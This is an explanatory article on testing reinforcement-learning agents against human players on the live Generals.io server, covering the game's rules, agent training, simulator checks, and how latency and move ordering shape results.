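# Testing learned agents against people on the live servers of real-time strategy games

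## What is tested when a learned agent plays strangers on a game server?

A learned agent is a program that learned to play through training instead of following rules its makers wrote. One way to test how well it plays is to connect it to a live server, the public server where people ordinarily play the game, and let it play rated games against whoever turns up. The usual alternative is a simulator, a private copy of the game in which the agent plays other programs.

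The best-documented recent case comes from Generals.io, a free browser strategy game that has been online since 2016 and draws several thousand players a week. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an unchanging agent that competed in the game's public one-against-one rankings from 8 April to 8 June 2026. Using two accounts, one of them named Average Joe, the agent played 1,147 rated games against 173 other accounts. One of its two accounts ranked first in each of the ten weekly tables.

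A program can join a game with very little setup. The *generals.io Node.js Bot example*, sample code for bot writers, registers a user name once and can then join the one-against-one queue with a single request. The server pairs it with whoever else is in the queue, without any prior arrangement. The opponent is usually a person, though in 78 of the 1,147 games it was another bot.

### The rules of Generals.io

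Two players share a rectangular grid of up to 23 by 23 cells. About a fifth of the cells are mountains, which nobody can enter, and most of the rest are plains. Between nine and eleven cells are castles (some players call them cities), which start out neutral with a garrison of 40 to 50 units each. Each player begins with a single cell, called the general. The two generals are at least 17 steps apart, and each has at least one castle within six cells. A player wins by capturing the other's general.

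A turn lasts half a second, and each player may make one move per turn. To move, a player picks an owned cell with at least two units and sends either all but one of them or half of them to the cell above, below, left or right. The server resolves both players' moves together. *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (Straka and Schmid, 2025), which describes an earlier agent, counts two of these turns as one, as the players' own guides do, so a 25-turn round in those texts equals 50 half-second turns.

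A player claims an empty plain by moving units onto it. In combat, each attacking unit cancels out one defending unit. If 41 units arrive at a castle that holds 40, one survives and the attacker takes the castle. If only 40 arrive, both sides lose all their units and the previous owner keeps the cell. One unit has to stay behind when a stack moves, so the attacker needs a stack of at least 42. *Generally Genius* (Bhatia, Davis and colleagues, 2023) gives the general rule that an attack succeeds when the attacking stack outnumbers the defenders by at least two.

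A player's general and each castle the player has captured produce one unit every second turn. On every 50th turn, each plain the player owns also gains one unit, so capturing a plain just before that turn brings its first extra unit about 25 seconds sooner than capturing it just after. A castle that takes 45 units to capture needs 90 turns to replace them, and its new owner is short of troops for much of that time.

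Each player sees only the cells they own and the eight cells around each of those. The fog of war hides the rest, usually including the enemy general for much of the game. But a scoreboard shows both players, on every turn, how many cells each owns and how many units each has in total.

### Reading the scoreboard

A player can use those two totals to infer what an opponent owns. Suppose that between turns 110 and 130 the opponent's land stays at 40 cells while their army grows from 90 to 100, and that nobody has been fighting. No 50-turn tick falls in that interval, so the ten new units must have come from generals and castles. A general alone makes ten units in twenty turns, so the opponent does not own a castle yet.

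Every occupied cell normally keeps one unit that cannot leave, so a player with 100 units on 40 cells can move about 60 of them. The *Generals.io 1v1 Guide* on the game's wiki calls this difference between army and land "free army" and advises players to watch the opponent's land counter. An opponent with 60 free units who has stopped claiming land is probably gathering them into one stack, which would be big enough to take any neutral castle on the map or capture a thinly guarded general.

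If the opponent's army total drops by 45 in one turn while their land rises by one, and the watching player has lost nothing, the opponent has just bought a castle. They now have 55 units on 41 cells, with only 14 free to move, so this is a good moment to attack them. If the total doesn't drop, the opponent may already be moving a stack through the fog, or they may have no stack at all. Moving units across one's own land changes neither number, so a player preparing an assault looks the same on the scoreboard as an idle one. The totals also don't show where the units are.

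### The game as a formal model

Researchers treat Generals.io as a partially observable stochastic game. *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues, 2004) defines such a game as having a set of agents, a set of states and a probability distribution over starting states. Each agent has a set of actions, a set of observations and a reward function. The definition also includes the probability of each combination of next state and observations, given the current state and all the agents' actions. At each stage, all agents choose their actions at the same time, and each then receives its own observation and reward.

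In the one-against-one version of Generals.io, the state $s_t$ is the whole board at turn $t$, including the owner and army of every cell. Player $i \in \{0, 1\}$ sees only an observation $o_t^{(i)}$, made up of the visible cells and the scoreboard, and chooses an action $a_t^{(i)}$. The rules determine the next state, $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$, from the current state and the joint action $a_t = (a_t^{(0)}, a_t^{(1)})$. Chance enters only when the server draws the map and places the generals.

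The reward is zero on every turn until the last, when the winner gets +1 and the loser −1, regardless of the margin of victory. An agent that wins with probability $p$ has an expected reward of $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$, so maximising the expected reward also maximises the chance of winning.

A policy is the rule a player uses to choose a move from what it has seen. It is written $\pi_\theta(a_t^{(i)} \mid h_t^{(i)})$, the probability of each possible move given the history $h_t^{(i)}$, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the neural network that computes it. The policy needs the history because the latest observation is incomplete. For example, a castle that a player saw on turn 60 may be hidden by fog on turn 200. On a full-size board, the network of Straka and colleagues assigns probabilities to 23 × 23 × 9 = 4,761 entries, since for each cell it can pass or send all or half of the units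 in one of four directions. A mask rules out illegal moves.

Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues (2019) refine the model in *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* by splitting each player's observation into a private part and a public part. Information is public if everyone receives it in a way that makes it obvious that everyone has it. The view through the fog is private, but the scoreboard is public, which limits bluffing. A player can hide where an army is but not that it exists, and knows that the opponent sees the same figures and can subtract the visible troops from the total.

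### Fog and simultaneous moves

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives two ways in which a game can have imperfect information: a player may not see some of the others' moves, or may not fully know the state of the game. Its example is poker, where the cards are unknown but the bets are open and made in turn. Generals.io has both kinds of imperfect information.

Even without fog, scouting could not tell a player what the opponent will do this turn, because both choose their moves at once. For example, an attacking stack may stand next to two weakly held cells while the defender has one reserve that can reach either cell this turn, but not both. According to the game's official change log, *Version History*, the server has carried out defensive moves before attacks since April 2025, so the reserve arrives in time if it goes to the attacked cell. Either player can exploit an opponent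 who always picks the same cell. If the two cells matter equally, each player does best to choose between them at random with equal odds.

Fog differs from the other player's simultaneous choice in that a player can reveal a dark region by taking land next to it, though this uses moves and units. Fog can also hide an army for a minute or more, whereas the simultaneous choice stays hidden for only a single turn, at least in the formal model. Over a real network connection, latency makes that interval longer.

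### From self-play to the ladder

Straka and colleagues trained their agent by self-play, in which an agent plays against copies of itself. Such an agent starts by moving at random and, over billions of turns in a simulator, adjusts its parameters toward the moves that led to wins. The researchers deployed one checkpoint, a saved copy of the parameters from late in training, on both accounts for the full two months. The agent did not learn from its games on the server, though the people it met could learn from playing it.

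The agent joined the server's ladder, a public ranking in which a matchmaking program pairs players for rated games. Generals.io displays each player's rating as a number of stars, calculated as estimated skill minus three times the uncertainty of the estimate. The matchmaker takes the stars into account when pairing players, and since 2022 players have also been able to request a rematch after a one-against-one game. An agent therefore faces different opponents as its rating rises.

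### What a live server adds and what it removes

An agent that has played only against itself has experienced only one kind of game. *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* (Straka, 2026), a walkthrough of the whole project, describes how plain self-play always drove the 2025 agent into a single style, gathering an army and attacking. This style took it from around 150th place on the ladder into the top 100. There, having trained only against other attackers, it lost to people who knew how to defend and build a lasting advantage.

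The fault might also have been found without people. Straka and Schmid later trained a version that favored land and castles, and in the simulator it won 71.9% of its games against the all-out attacker. But somebody first has to think of building that opponent. Strangers on a ladder bring styles that no researcher had to imagine, and they adapt. A player who keeps losing can watch the replays and come back with a plan, which a fixed program cannot do.

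A simulator also leaves out time pressure, because it can hold each turn until both moves have been computed. The live game advances every half second, whether or not the agent's move has arrived.

Checking that the simulator has the rules right doesn't require live play. Straka and colleagues fed the moves from 10,000 recorded ranked games into their simulator and compared the board after each of the 3.9 million turns with the one the game's own engine produced. The boards matched in every cell. So for this agent, playing on the ladder added only human opponents and the clock.

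The researchers gave up control over the sample because they arranged none of the rated games. Opponents depended on the matchmaker and on who was playing at the time, which made the sample lopsided. Of the 1,147 games, Mithraaaa played 249, using several accounts, and Kongbai played another 130, so two people account for a third of the total.

Strangers also don't always try. Straka and Schmid collected 347,000 old replays for training and found many in which players sat idle or refused to finish. After they filtered out these games and filtered for game version and playing strength, 16,320 remained. In the 2026 record, eleven of the rated games contain no moves. Connection failures also affect scores. In an unrated 23-game series against the 2025 agent, the new agent lost only one game, because its own connection failed.

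Tests on a live server are also harder to repeat. Straka and colleagues tested whether averaging a network's parameters over the course of training helps by playing 58,500 games in the simulator, with each version in each seat equally often. By the end of training, the averaged network won roughly 55 games in 100. An advantage of that size would be hard to detect on the ladder, where a ranked game takes about three minutes, the map is new every time and the opponent may be tired.

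The server also changes over time. The *Version History* records that in February 2025 the site began to even out starting positions on ladder maps, and in April 2025 it changed the order in which it resolves moves. A season reset fell in the middle of the agent's two months. On two event weekends between April and September 2026, the ladder ran with map features that are not part of the base game.

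In exchange, the researchers got an unusually complete record. The site stores a replay of each game, and Straka and colleagues released the files for all 1,147, with a script that plays them back move by move. Anyone can look up how a particular game went, but nobody can rerun it with a different agent against the same person in the same mood.

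## Which agents have played on Generals.io, and how do they reach the server?

People began writing bots for Generals.io soon after the game came out in November 2016. On 1 February 2017 the site opened a separate server where bots and people could play each other, and published an API, a documented set of messages that a program can exchange with the server. In *generals.io Bot API*, Zhou, one of the game's main developers, announced both and offered more than 200,000 replays of real games as training data.

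Bhatia and colleagues list three bots from that year that used neural networks. One of them, AlphaGenerals, copied the moves of human players. But Flobot, which uses no learning, was the strongest bot that anyone could download, and later researchers measured their own bots against it.

### Flobot, HASP and Human.exe

Flobot follows five hand-written routines. For the first 25 turns it lets units build up on its general, then sends them toward the middle of the map to clear fog. It sends a second wave at turn 50. After that it gathers units back to the general. When its land produces new units, it uses them to expand its border. Once it sees an enemy cell, it looks for the path of least resistance into enemy territory. Once it sees the enemy general, it calculates how many units it needs, allowing for those the enemy will produce in the meantime, then collects that many and attacks. If the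 attack fails, it starts collecting again.

Flobot's simple rules had a fault that made it win more often when it started on the left side of the map. Bhatia and colleagues had Flobot play itself 102 times and recorded where each copy started. Neither side of the map is better, so Flobot should have won about half its games from each. It won 64% of its games from the top left and 67% from the bottom left, but only 40% from the top right and 29% from the bottom right. After the researchers changed its pathfinding, the results evened out.

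In 2018 Xu and colleagues presented HASP (Hierarchical Agent with Self-Play). One part of a hierarchical agent chooses among several lower-level behaviours, and another part carries out the chosen one. Xu and colleagues reported that HASP won 77% of its games against Flobot. As Straka and Schmid point out, HASP had trained against Flobot, so the figure is a poor guide to how it would have done against unfamiliar opponents.

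Human.exe, written by a hobbyist known as EklipZ, was the best bot on the ladder for years and wins nearly every game against Flobot or HASP. It doesn't learn either. According to Straka and colleagues, every turn it goes through about thirty plans in a fixed order of priority and plays the first one that applies. Standard algorithms work out the details of each plan. To gather an army, Human.exe looks for a connected set of cells that yields many units for few moves (a prize-collecting Steiner tree). To expand, it treats the map as a network of regions and finds the most efficient way to move units through it. It then solves a knapsack problem to choose the set of candidate paths that gains the most within a given number of turns. A separate planner looks for chokepoints where it can intercept an attack.

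Human.exe also estimates what the fog hides. If a stack of 60 units disappears near a fork between mountains, the program can track its possible positions along both branches until an army reappears. It uses the scoreboard, much as a good player does, to estimate how much land and army is out of sight, and it narrows down where the enemy general is from the places where armies emerge. EklipZ had to devise and code each of these inferences.

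### How zero v3 learned

Training for zero v3, Straka and Schmid's 2025 agent, started from filtered human replays. *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* describes discarded games that ran to twenty thousand moves with both players idle. A network trained to predict the next move in such games learned to do nothing, because that was the most common move. Straka and Schmid dropped games of more than 1,000 turns and games in which either player moved on fewer than 80% of turns. They also required at least one player to have 70 stars or more, because training on a larger set that included weaker players produced a weaker agent.

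The 16,320 games that remained hold about nine million moves. Training the network to imitate these moves, a method known as behavior cloning, took three hours on one GPU. The training raises the probability that the network's policy gives to the move the human made. A second output, the value, predicts who will win. After this stage alone, the agent ranked around 150th on the ladder, though Straka and Schmid found it narrow and easy to exploit.

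Next came reinforcement learning with an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO. The agent plays a batch of games and asks of each move whether things went better than the value output had predicted. With $r_t$ the reward at turn $t$, $V$ the predicted value and $\gamma$ a discount on later rewards, the surprise on a single turn is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

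Suppose the value was +0.1 before a move and +0.3 after it, on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win). With no discount and no reward yet, the surprise is +0.2. The full estimate, called the advantage and written $\hat{A}_t$, adds the surprises of later turns with shrinking weights, because a good move may take a while to show its benefit. In zero v3, each later turn has 0.95 times the weight of the previous one, before any discount.

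PPO then makes moves with a positive advantage more likely and moves with a negative one less likely, within limits. It maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right],$$

where $\rho_t$ is the move's new probability divided by its old one. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the value in the 2026 agent, a good move that had a 10% probability earns no further credit once it passes 12%. This keeps one lucky batch of games from overturning the whole policy.

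A game lasts hundreds of turns, so a reward that comes only at the end gives little guidance about any single move. Straka and Schmid added reward shaping, a small extra reward on every turn:

$$r_{\text{shaped}} = r + \gamma\,\phi(s') - \phi(s).$$

The potential $\phi$ measures how far ahead the agent is in material, with a weight of 0.3 on land, 0.3 on army and 0.4 on castles. Each part is a logarithm of the agent's total divided by the opponent's, so having twice the opponent's total raises the potential as much as having half of it lowers the potential. If a move raises the potential from 0.10 to 0.25, the agent immediately gets a reward of 0.15, and if it later loses that lead, it gets a reward of −0.15. When the potential is zero at the end of the game and there is no discount, these rewards add up to minus the starting potential whatever the agent does, so the best strategy is the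 same with or without shaping. Shaping does change how quickly training finds a good strategy, and which one it finds on a limited budget. In this case, it drew the agent away from the all-out attacks it had settled on.

In the last stage of training, the agent played against a pool of three earlier versions of itself. According to the walkthrough, the pool started with three agents that had different shaping weights, so one expanded harder, another hoarded units and another went for castles. Pool members always played their most probable move, because against opponents that moved partly at random the agent had concentrated on exploiting their accidental mistakes. The agent replaced the oldest member when it won 45% of its games against the pool while choosing its own moves partly at random. That win rate would be about 55% if it too always played its most probable move. The best agent trained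 for 36 hours on one GPU.

Straka and Schmid ran 2,000 games between each pair of versions. The version with the pool beat the version without it in 70.2% of games, but both versions won 73.6% against the original imitation agent. The pool clearly helped the agent beat its predecessor, though there is less evidence that it helped against a different kind of player. The finished agent won 54.8% of 529 games against Human.exe.

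### The 2026 agent

For the next agent, Straka and colleagues dropped the human games, the reward shaping and the pool of opponents, and replaced them mostly with a larger volume of simulated play. The 2025 simulator ran about 3,500 turns per second on an ordinary processor, and the GPU was idle much of the time. Straka rewrote it in JAX, a library that compiles numerical code to run on GPUs, and it now runs 42.8 million turns per second on one GPU when the moves are random.

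The network is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with 15.35 million parameters. It receives the board as 38 grids of numbers and divides it into 64 patches of 3 by 3 cells. For each cell now in fog, some of the grids store the last enemy army seen there and how long ago it was seen. Zero v3 recorded neither. Two more inputs hold the opponent's land and army totals over the last 512 turns, so the network can learn for itself how to use the scoreboard.

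The network started from random parameters and trained by playing both sides, with a reward only for winning or losing. A player that moves at random almost never reaches a general 17 steps away, so at first the agent would have had almost no wins or losses to learn from. Straka and colleagues therefore started the generals 2–6 steps apart. Whenever the agent won at least 60% of 512 test games against a random mover, they increased the distance, first to 4–8 steps, then 6–13, then 11–17, and finally the full 17–28.

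In each round of training, every GPU played 512 games in parallel for 512 turns, which gave 524,288 positions counting both players. The program computed the advantage of the move in each position, then updated the network only on the quarter with the largest advantages, positive or negative. Many positions come from games that one side has effectively won, where no move makes much difference. This filtering cut a round from about 20 seconds to 9.

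The version that played on the ladder was a running average of the parameters. After each round $t$, the average $\bar\theta$ moved a thousandth of the way toward the current parameters $\theta$:

$$\bar\theta_t = 0.999\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + 0.001\,\theta_t.$$

In effect, this averages over roughly the last thousand rounds. It hurts early in training, because after 1,000 rounds more than a third of the average still comes from the untrained network. From round 4,000 onward, the average was stronger in every comparison Straka and colleagues ran. They suspect it also preserves ways to counter styles of play that the newest version no longer meets in self-play, but they did not test this.

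The training run took seven days on four GPUs. By round 38,000, the checkpoint used for deployment, the agent had played about 40 billion simulated turns, or some 630 years of play at the live game's pace.

Smaller networks learned faster at first with shaping than without it. Straka and colleagues trained four pairs of them on 18 by 18 boards, with shaping for one network in each pair. After a day the shaped networks led by about 150 points of Elo, a rating scale on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of games. After two days the lead had shrunk to about 90 points, with two pairs level and the shaped network still far ahead in the other two. According to the walkthrough, shaping slows early learning and later destabilises it, but the paper's paired runs do not support this. Straka and colleagues expect the lead to go on shrinking with more training. Nobody has trained a shaped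 agent at full scale, so the 2026 agent shows only that an agent can do without shaping when it has this much computing.

The learned agent also seems to have formed something like the belief about the enemy general's location that EklipZ programmed by hand. Straka and colleagues found that one of its attention heads, the transformer components that determine how much weight each part of the input gets, tends to focus on the hidden general. Over 2,048 self-play games, in positions where the players had met but the general was still unseen, this head focused most strongly on the correct patch 32% of the time, compared with 1.6% for a random guess. This doesn't prove that the agent uses the head to choose its moves.

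### From the checkpoint to the server

The sample code in the *generals.io Node.js Bot example* shows how a bot and the server communicate. When a game starts, the server tells the bot which player it is. Every turn, the server sends an update containing only what changed. The update alternates between a count of numbers to keep and a count of numbers to replace, with the new values after each replacement count, so 1, 1, 3 means "keep one number, then replace one with 3". The bot uses these updates to rebuild a list with the size of the board, the army on each cell and a code for each cell's owner or terrain. Castles and mountains in the fog share one code, so they look the same until someone scouts them. To move, the bot sends the number of the cell to leave and the number of the cell to enter.

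The sample bot connects to the bot server, but the 2026 agent had to play on the server people use. Bhatia and colleagues complained in 2023 that the official documentation left out much of the protocol, so developers had to work it out from the messages. In the walkthrough, Straka thanks EklipZ for help connecting to the real servers. Connecting is easier for later developers because the simulator's software package, *Generals.io Bots*, includes a function that takes an agent, a user name and a game lobby and keeps the agent playing in that lobby.

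Code must convert the server's messages into the 38 observation layers the network trained on. Straka and colleagues used the same observation code in the simulator and on the server. Two separate versions could easily disagree. For example, one layer holds the position within the 50-turn cycle of land bonuses. If the live code counted turns from one and the simulator from zero, the agent would time its expansion slightly wrong in every game, and anyone watching would mistake the error for poor play.

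Straka and colleagues ran the frozen checkpoint on two accounts, Average Joe and L_7d_gae90_30k_ema, which let them collect games twice as fast. Average Joe played 596 of the 1,147 rated games and L_7d_gae90_30k_ema played 551. The matchmaker also paired the two accounts with each other 31 times, and the researchers left those games out. L_7d_gae90_30k_ema was new on 8 April, but earlier development versions had already played as Average Joe, so Average Joe's rating did not start from scratch.

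The agent ran on a laptop without a GPU. It needed less than 2 gigabytes of memory and typically chose a move in 32 milliseconds, a small part of the half-second turn.

### Checking the simulator against the game

An agent trained in a simulator learns the simulator's rules, so before crediting its live results to its play, one needs to know that the server uses the same rules. To check this, Straka and colleagues replayed 10,000 ranked games containing 6,306,208 moves. Their reference engine was the program that the site sends to browsers to show replays.

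Besides matching the reference board after every turn, the simulator had to accept every recorded move and end each game as it had really ended. It did both in all 10,000 games. In the 6,236 that ended with a capture, the same player captured the general on the same turn as in the recorded game. In the other 3,764, which ended with a resignation, the simulator never ended the game before the player resigned.

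Agreement on every cell is a strict test because errors compound. If a simulator gave castles their new unit on odd turns instead of even ones, the boards would differ within the first turn or two, since generals follow the same rule. The only difference found comes after the final capture, when the site's program still adds the winner's new units for that turn but the simulator has already stopped.

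The check used the site's program as it was on 20 September 2026, but most of the games were from April to June. The older games still ended as recorded, so no rule that affected them can have changed in between. All 1,136 of the agent's own rated games that contain any moves also passed.

A replay includes its own starting board, so replaying it cannot show whether the simulator generates maps the way the server does. Straka and colleagues tested their map generator for the distance between the generals, the share of mountains and the number of castles, but not for the balancing of starting positions, which the server added in February 2025, according to *Version History*. The simulator's maps may therefore differ from the server's, but this probably did the agent little harm, since many random maps are fair anyway.

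### Why old rules spoil a live result

The site has changed its rules many times since 2016, and each change can leave an agent subtly out of date. Until April 2025, the server used a rotating priority to decide which of two conflicting moves to carry out first. It then began to put defensive moves first. An older release of the simulator showed the agent on every turn whether it had the rotating priority, but the rewritten simulator that strakam describes in *Generals.io Bots* no longer does.

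Suppose someone had put an agent trained under the old rule on the ladder that summer. With an enemy stack next to its general and the priority against it, the agent might have counterattacked, because it had learned that reinforcements would arrive too late. Under the new rule, they would have arrived in time. In the replay, the agent would seem not to know how to defend, and a researcher might spend weeks changing the training to fix a weakness caused by one outdated line in the simulator.

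Such a mismatch makes an agent's losses harder to interpret than its wins. People on the ladder practise under the current rules, so an outdated agent that beats them has probably earned the win. The exception is a rule change during a test, when people also have to relearn the game and may do so more slowly than a researcher can retrain a program.

Since June 2022, the server has made players in one-against-one games surrender if, 35 seconds in, they have no castle, hold fewer than ten cells and have not yet met the opponent. The rule is meant to remove absent players. A simulator doesn't need it, but an agent that trained without it and learned to hoard units on its general for the first minute would forfeit games on the server.

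The data for imitation learning has the same problem. Before 16 December 2016, castles did not look like mountains in the fog, so players could head for a castle they had not yet scouted. A network trained to copy their moves under today's fog rules would learn to act on information it doesn't have. Straka and Schmid avoided this by keeping only games from the newest version, which left them with a much smaller dataset.

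In 2026 the organisers of a contest for Generals.io bots changed the one-against-one rules so that people could not enter their existing bots unchanged (Arnold, 2026, *Generals bot competition*). Arnold, who had little experience with this kind of training and about $1,000 of donated computing, came third of 116 in the first, one-week phase. The developer of the top entry also had a bot on Generals.io itself, and by then that bot ranked first in the world.

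## How do latency and queued moves affect play?

On the live server, the board changes twice a second, and an order counts for a turn only if it reaches the server before that turn ends. The 2026 agent trained in a simulator with no such deadline. The result of a live game therefore depends on how quickly a player's choices arrive as well as how good they are, and the two effects are hard to separate afterwards.

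### Where the half second goes

At the start of each turn the server sends both players an update. The player's machine brings its copy of the board up to date, the player picks a move, and the order travels back to the server, which carries it out when the turn ends. Let $L$ be the latency, the total time from the sending of the update to the arrival of the order. An order based on the board of turn $t$ takes effect in turn $t+d$, where

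$$d = \left\lfloor \frac{L}{0.5\ \text{s}} \right\rfloor$$

and the brackets mean rounding down. Only whole turns matter. A player who answers in 40 ms and one who answers in 480 ms both have $d=0$, while a player who needs 510 ms is a full turn behind both of them.

Straka and colleagues timed their agent over 5,190 turns from 23 games. Its neural network took a median of 32 ms to choose a move, with a 99th percentile of 37 ms, and never took more than 45 ms after the first turn of a game. That leaves about 468 ms of a typical turn, and 455 ms of the slowest after the first, for the round trip to the server and the rest of the program. Round trips between continents usually take well under 300 ms, so the agent should have had $d=0$ on almost any working connection. Straka and colleagues give no figures for network time, so this is inferred rather than measured.

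The agent could have used a slower network and still moved in time. According to *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, the network learned more from each game with patches of 3 by 3 cells than with patches of 4 by 4, and patches of 2 by 2 might be stronger still. But 2 by 2 patches would raise the number of patches from 64 to 144 and make the attention step take about five times as much computation, so Straka kept 3 by 3 to speed up training. Even if the whole network had run five times slower, a move would have taken about 160 ms.

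A person faces the same two network trips, and also has to notice the change, decide and press a key. Suppose this takes 450 ms. With a round trip of 30 ms, the order arrives after 480 ms, in time for the current turn. With a round trip of 100 ms, it arrives after 550 ms and misses the turn. So 70 ms of extra network time can delay a person's order by a whole turn, while the agent's order would still arrive in time until its round trip came close to half a second.

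According to the *Version History*, the site's developers opened a European server in December 2016 and soon began suggesting that European players switch to it. Since August 2025 the game has tried several routes to the server and picked the least laggy, to help international players. Such improvements help people near the half-second limit much more than they help a program.

Some of the delay that players notice is only on the screen. Gambetta explains in *Fast-Paced Multiplayer (Part II)* that when a game waits for the server before drawing anything, a character may start moving half a second after the key press, because the command has to reach the server and the result has to come back. Games usually avoid this by having the player's machine draw the expected result immediately and correct it later. Generals.io immediately shows an order as an arrow on the map, which makes the controls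 feel prompt, although the board doesn't change any sooner.

### Premoving

Players can enter moves before the turns on which they happen, which is called premoving. Bhatia and colleagues describe how commands go into a queue and the server carries out one queued move per tick. A player can enter a path of ten cells in a second or two and watch it play out over five seconds.

In November 2016 the developers added a key that clears the move queue, and in January 2017 they added one that takes back the last move. Later that January they let players queue paths through neutral and enemy land, partly to reduce the effect of ping, the round-trip time to the server. Since December 2024 players have been able to queue a stack split and then queue moves for the other half before the split happens.

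Straka and Schmid argue that half a second is more than enough time to decide, because players routinely premove. This is right for much of a game. Claiming empty land in the opening, or moving units forward across one's own territory, takes a long run of moves that a player can queue in advance. While the queue runs, the player can think about what to do next.

The replays show that the clock doesn't leave people idle for most of the game. In the 10,000 ranked games that Straka and colleagues used to check their simulator, players moved on about 81% of the turns available to them. Deliberate waiting may account for roughly six of the remaining 19 percentage points, since the games averaged 388 turns and Bhatia and colleagues describe an opening in which players wait about 24 turns for units to build up.

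But a queue holds only decisions that a player could make before seeing how the board changed. Let $R$ be the result of the game and $h_t$ everything the player has seen up to turn $t$. Against a given opponent,

$$\max_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+n-1}} \mathbb{E}[R \mid h_t] \;\le\; \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}[R \mid h_t].$$

On the left, the player fixes the next $n$ moves now. On the right, the player follows a policy $\pi$ that picks each move after seeing the board on that turn. The left side can't be larger, because a policy can ignore what it sees and play the fixed list. The two sides are equal when nothing the player might learn during those $n$ turns would change the plan, which is often nearly true in the opening and rarely true in a fight.

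Suppose a player queues six moves, which take three seconds, to march a stack east through the fog. After the second move the stack has 40 units, and an enemy army of 50 comes into view on the cell diagonally ahead. If the player needs a total of 600 ms to notice the army, clear the queue, enter a retreat and get the order to the server, the order misses the third turn. The queued third move then takes 39 units one cell further east. If the enemy has stayed still, they are now directly beside it. The player's retreat takes effect in the fourth turn, but the enemy attacks in the same turn, and since April 2025 the server has carried out a chasing move before the move of the stack it chases. The enemy sends 49 units into the 39 and destroys the stack, with ten of the attacking units surviving.

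The agent lost two turns to the 600 ms, one on an outdated move and one on a retreat that came too late. An agent with $d=0$ would have seen the enemy after the second move and stepped back on the third turn, when the enemy was still two moves away. This situation is common because an army coming out of the fog is already within a move or two of contact.

Players queue fewer moves when they expect trouble, which leaves them less attention for the rest of the game. The agent doesn't face this tradeoff because it picks one move each turn from the newest board. The walkthrough describes close fights as fast exchanges that reward precise movement. Straka and Schmid noticed that even their 2025 agent was exceptionally good at sidestepping when two armies approached each other, using manoeuvres they had not seen from top players. Their argument about premoving does not cover these close fights,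 where their agent looked least human.

Speed alone doesn't win, however, and choosing a new move every turn helps most when a player already chooses well. Human.exe does this too, but its rating never exceeded 77 stars in its 13 rated games against the 2026 agent, while the best people were above 100.

### When two orders collide

Both players' orders for a turn belong to the same instant, but the server has to process them in some sequence, and the sequence can decide a fight. Since 1 April 2025, according to the *Version History*, the order has been:

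1. chasing moves, which attack an enemy stack that is trying to leave its cell;
2. defensive moves, from one friendly cell to another;
3. other moves, with the larger stack first;
4. attacks on a general, after everything else.

If two moves still tie, the old rotating priority decides, which the developers expected about once in 10,000 moves.

Suppose a general holds ten units, with an enemy stack of 31 and a friendly stack of 26 next to it. Both stacks move onto the general in the same turn, each leaving one unit behind. The 25 reinforcements arrive first and bring the garrison to 35, so the 30 attackers fail and five defenders survive. If the attackers arrived first, they would meet only ten defenders and end the game. A defender who notices the danger only when the enemy is next to the general can therefore still save it if the order arrives within the turn.

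The new sequence helps slower players a little, because they no longer need to be a turn early to be sure of a defence. It also removes an advantage that programs had under the rotating priority. An agent built on the older release of *Generals.io Bots* could read whose move came first, while a person had to keep count during a fight.

The chasing rule has the opposite effect. A stack that waits until an enemy is beside it can no longer escape, because the enemy's move always lands first. Its owner has to see the threat and move the stack a turn earlier, which a player with $d=0$ can do more often than a player who is one turn behind.

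Generals.io at first favored earlier players, presumably those listed first, so in a duel the same person would have won every tie. In January 2017 the developers began to rotate the priority. Two days later they switched to reversing it, which they thought fairer, and six days after that they announced that the reversal now worked. None of these rules depends on when an order arrives within the half second, so an order that arrives after 10 ms has no advantage over one that arrives after 490 ms.

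Other games do reward faster players. In Warzone, a turn-based conquest game, the time players take helps determine who goes first, and a team is placed by its slowest member, according to the help page *Move Order*. The game reduces this effect by reversing the sequence for each further round of orders. Iron Curtain, a strategy-game engine, is designed to order commands by fractions of a tick. A relay server estimates when each player gave an order, limits that estimate to times that are plausible for the player's connection, and sorts the commands accordingly. The limits keep players from gaining an advantage by changing their computer's clock. The server drops orders that miss their tick. On such an engine, a program that responds in 32 ms would benefit from its speed in almost every close contest, even against people who never miss a tick.

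Many strategy games delay everyone's orders by a few ticks so that each order can reach all the machines in time. The developer wraitii (2022) put this delay at 800 to 1,000 ms in the free strategy game 0 A.D., with turns of 200 ms and commands scheduled three turns ahead (*the time between click and reaction is noticeably huge in multiplayer games*). The delay evens out differences in connection that are smaller than the delay itself, but it doesn't even out reaction times. If a program decides 500 ms sooner than a person, its order still takes effect about 500 ms sooner.

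### A decision process with delay

The formal model of the game assumed that both players' moves for turn $t$ take effect in turn $t$. With delays $d_0$ and $d_1$, the board changes according to

$$s_{t+1} = f\left(s_t,\ a^{(0)}_{t-d_0},\ a^{(1)}_{t-d_1}\right).$$

The board $s_t$ is now no longer enough to describe the situation. Two identical boards can lead to different futures if a player has already ordered a retreat in one and an attack in the other, and neither order has taken effect. The full state has to include the pending orders of both players:

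$$x_t = \left(s_t,\ a^{(0)}_{t-d_0},\dots,a^{(0)}_{t-1},\ a^{(1)}_{t-d_1},\dots,a^{(1)}_{t-1}\right).$$

Each turn, each player's oldest pending order takes effect, the rest move up one place, and the newest order joins the end of the queue. The next state then depends only on $x_t$ and the new orders, so the usual reinforcement learning methods apply again. Players know their own pending orders but not their opponent's, so the opponent's queue is also hidden information.

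In a game without an opponent or any chance events, a delay would hardly matter after the first few turns. The player could work out exactly where the pending orders lead and plan from there. In Generals.io the opponent keeps moving in the meantime. An enemy stack can move to any of four neighboring cells or stay where it is, so on open ground it could be in

$$2n^2 + 2n + 1$$

places after $n$ turns. When a player's order takes effect, the enemy has had $d+1$ turns that the player could not see when choosing. That makes five possible cells for $d=0$, 13 for $d=1$ and 25 for $d=2$. Even the fastest player has to guess among five, because the moves are simultaneous. The person with a response time of 600 ms has to guess among 13.

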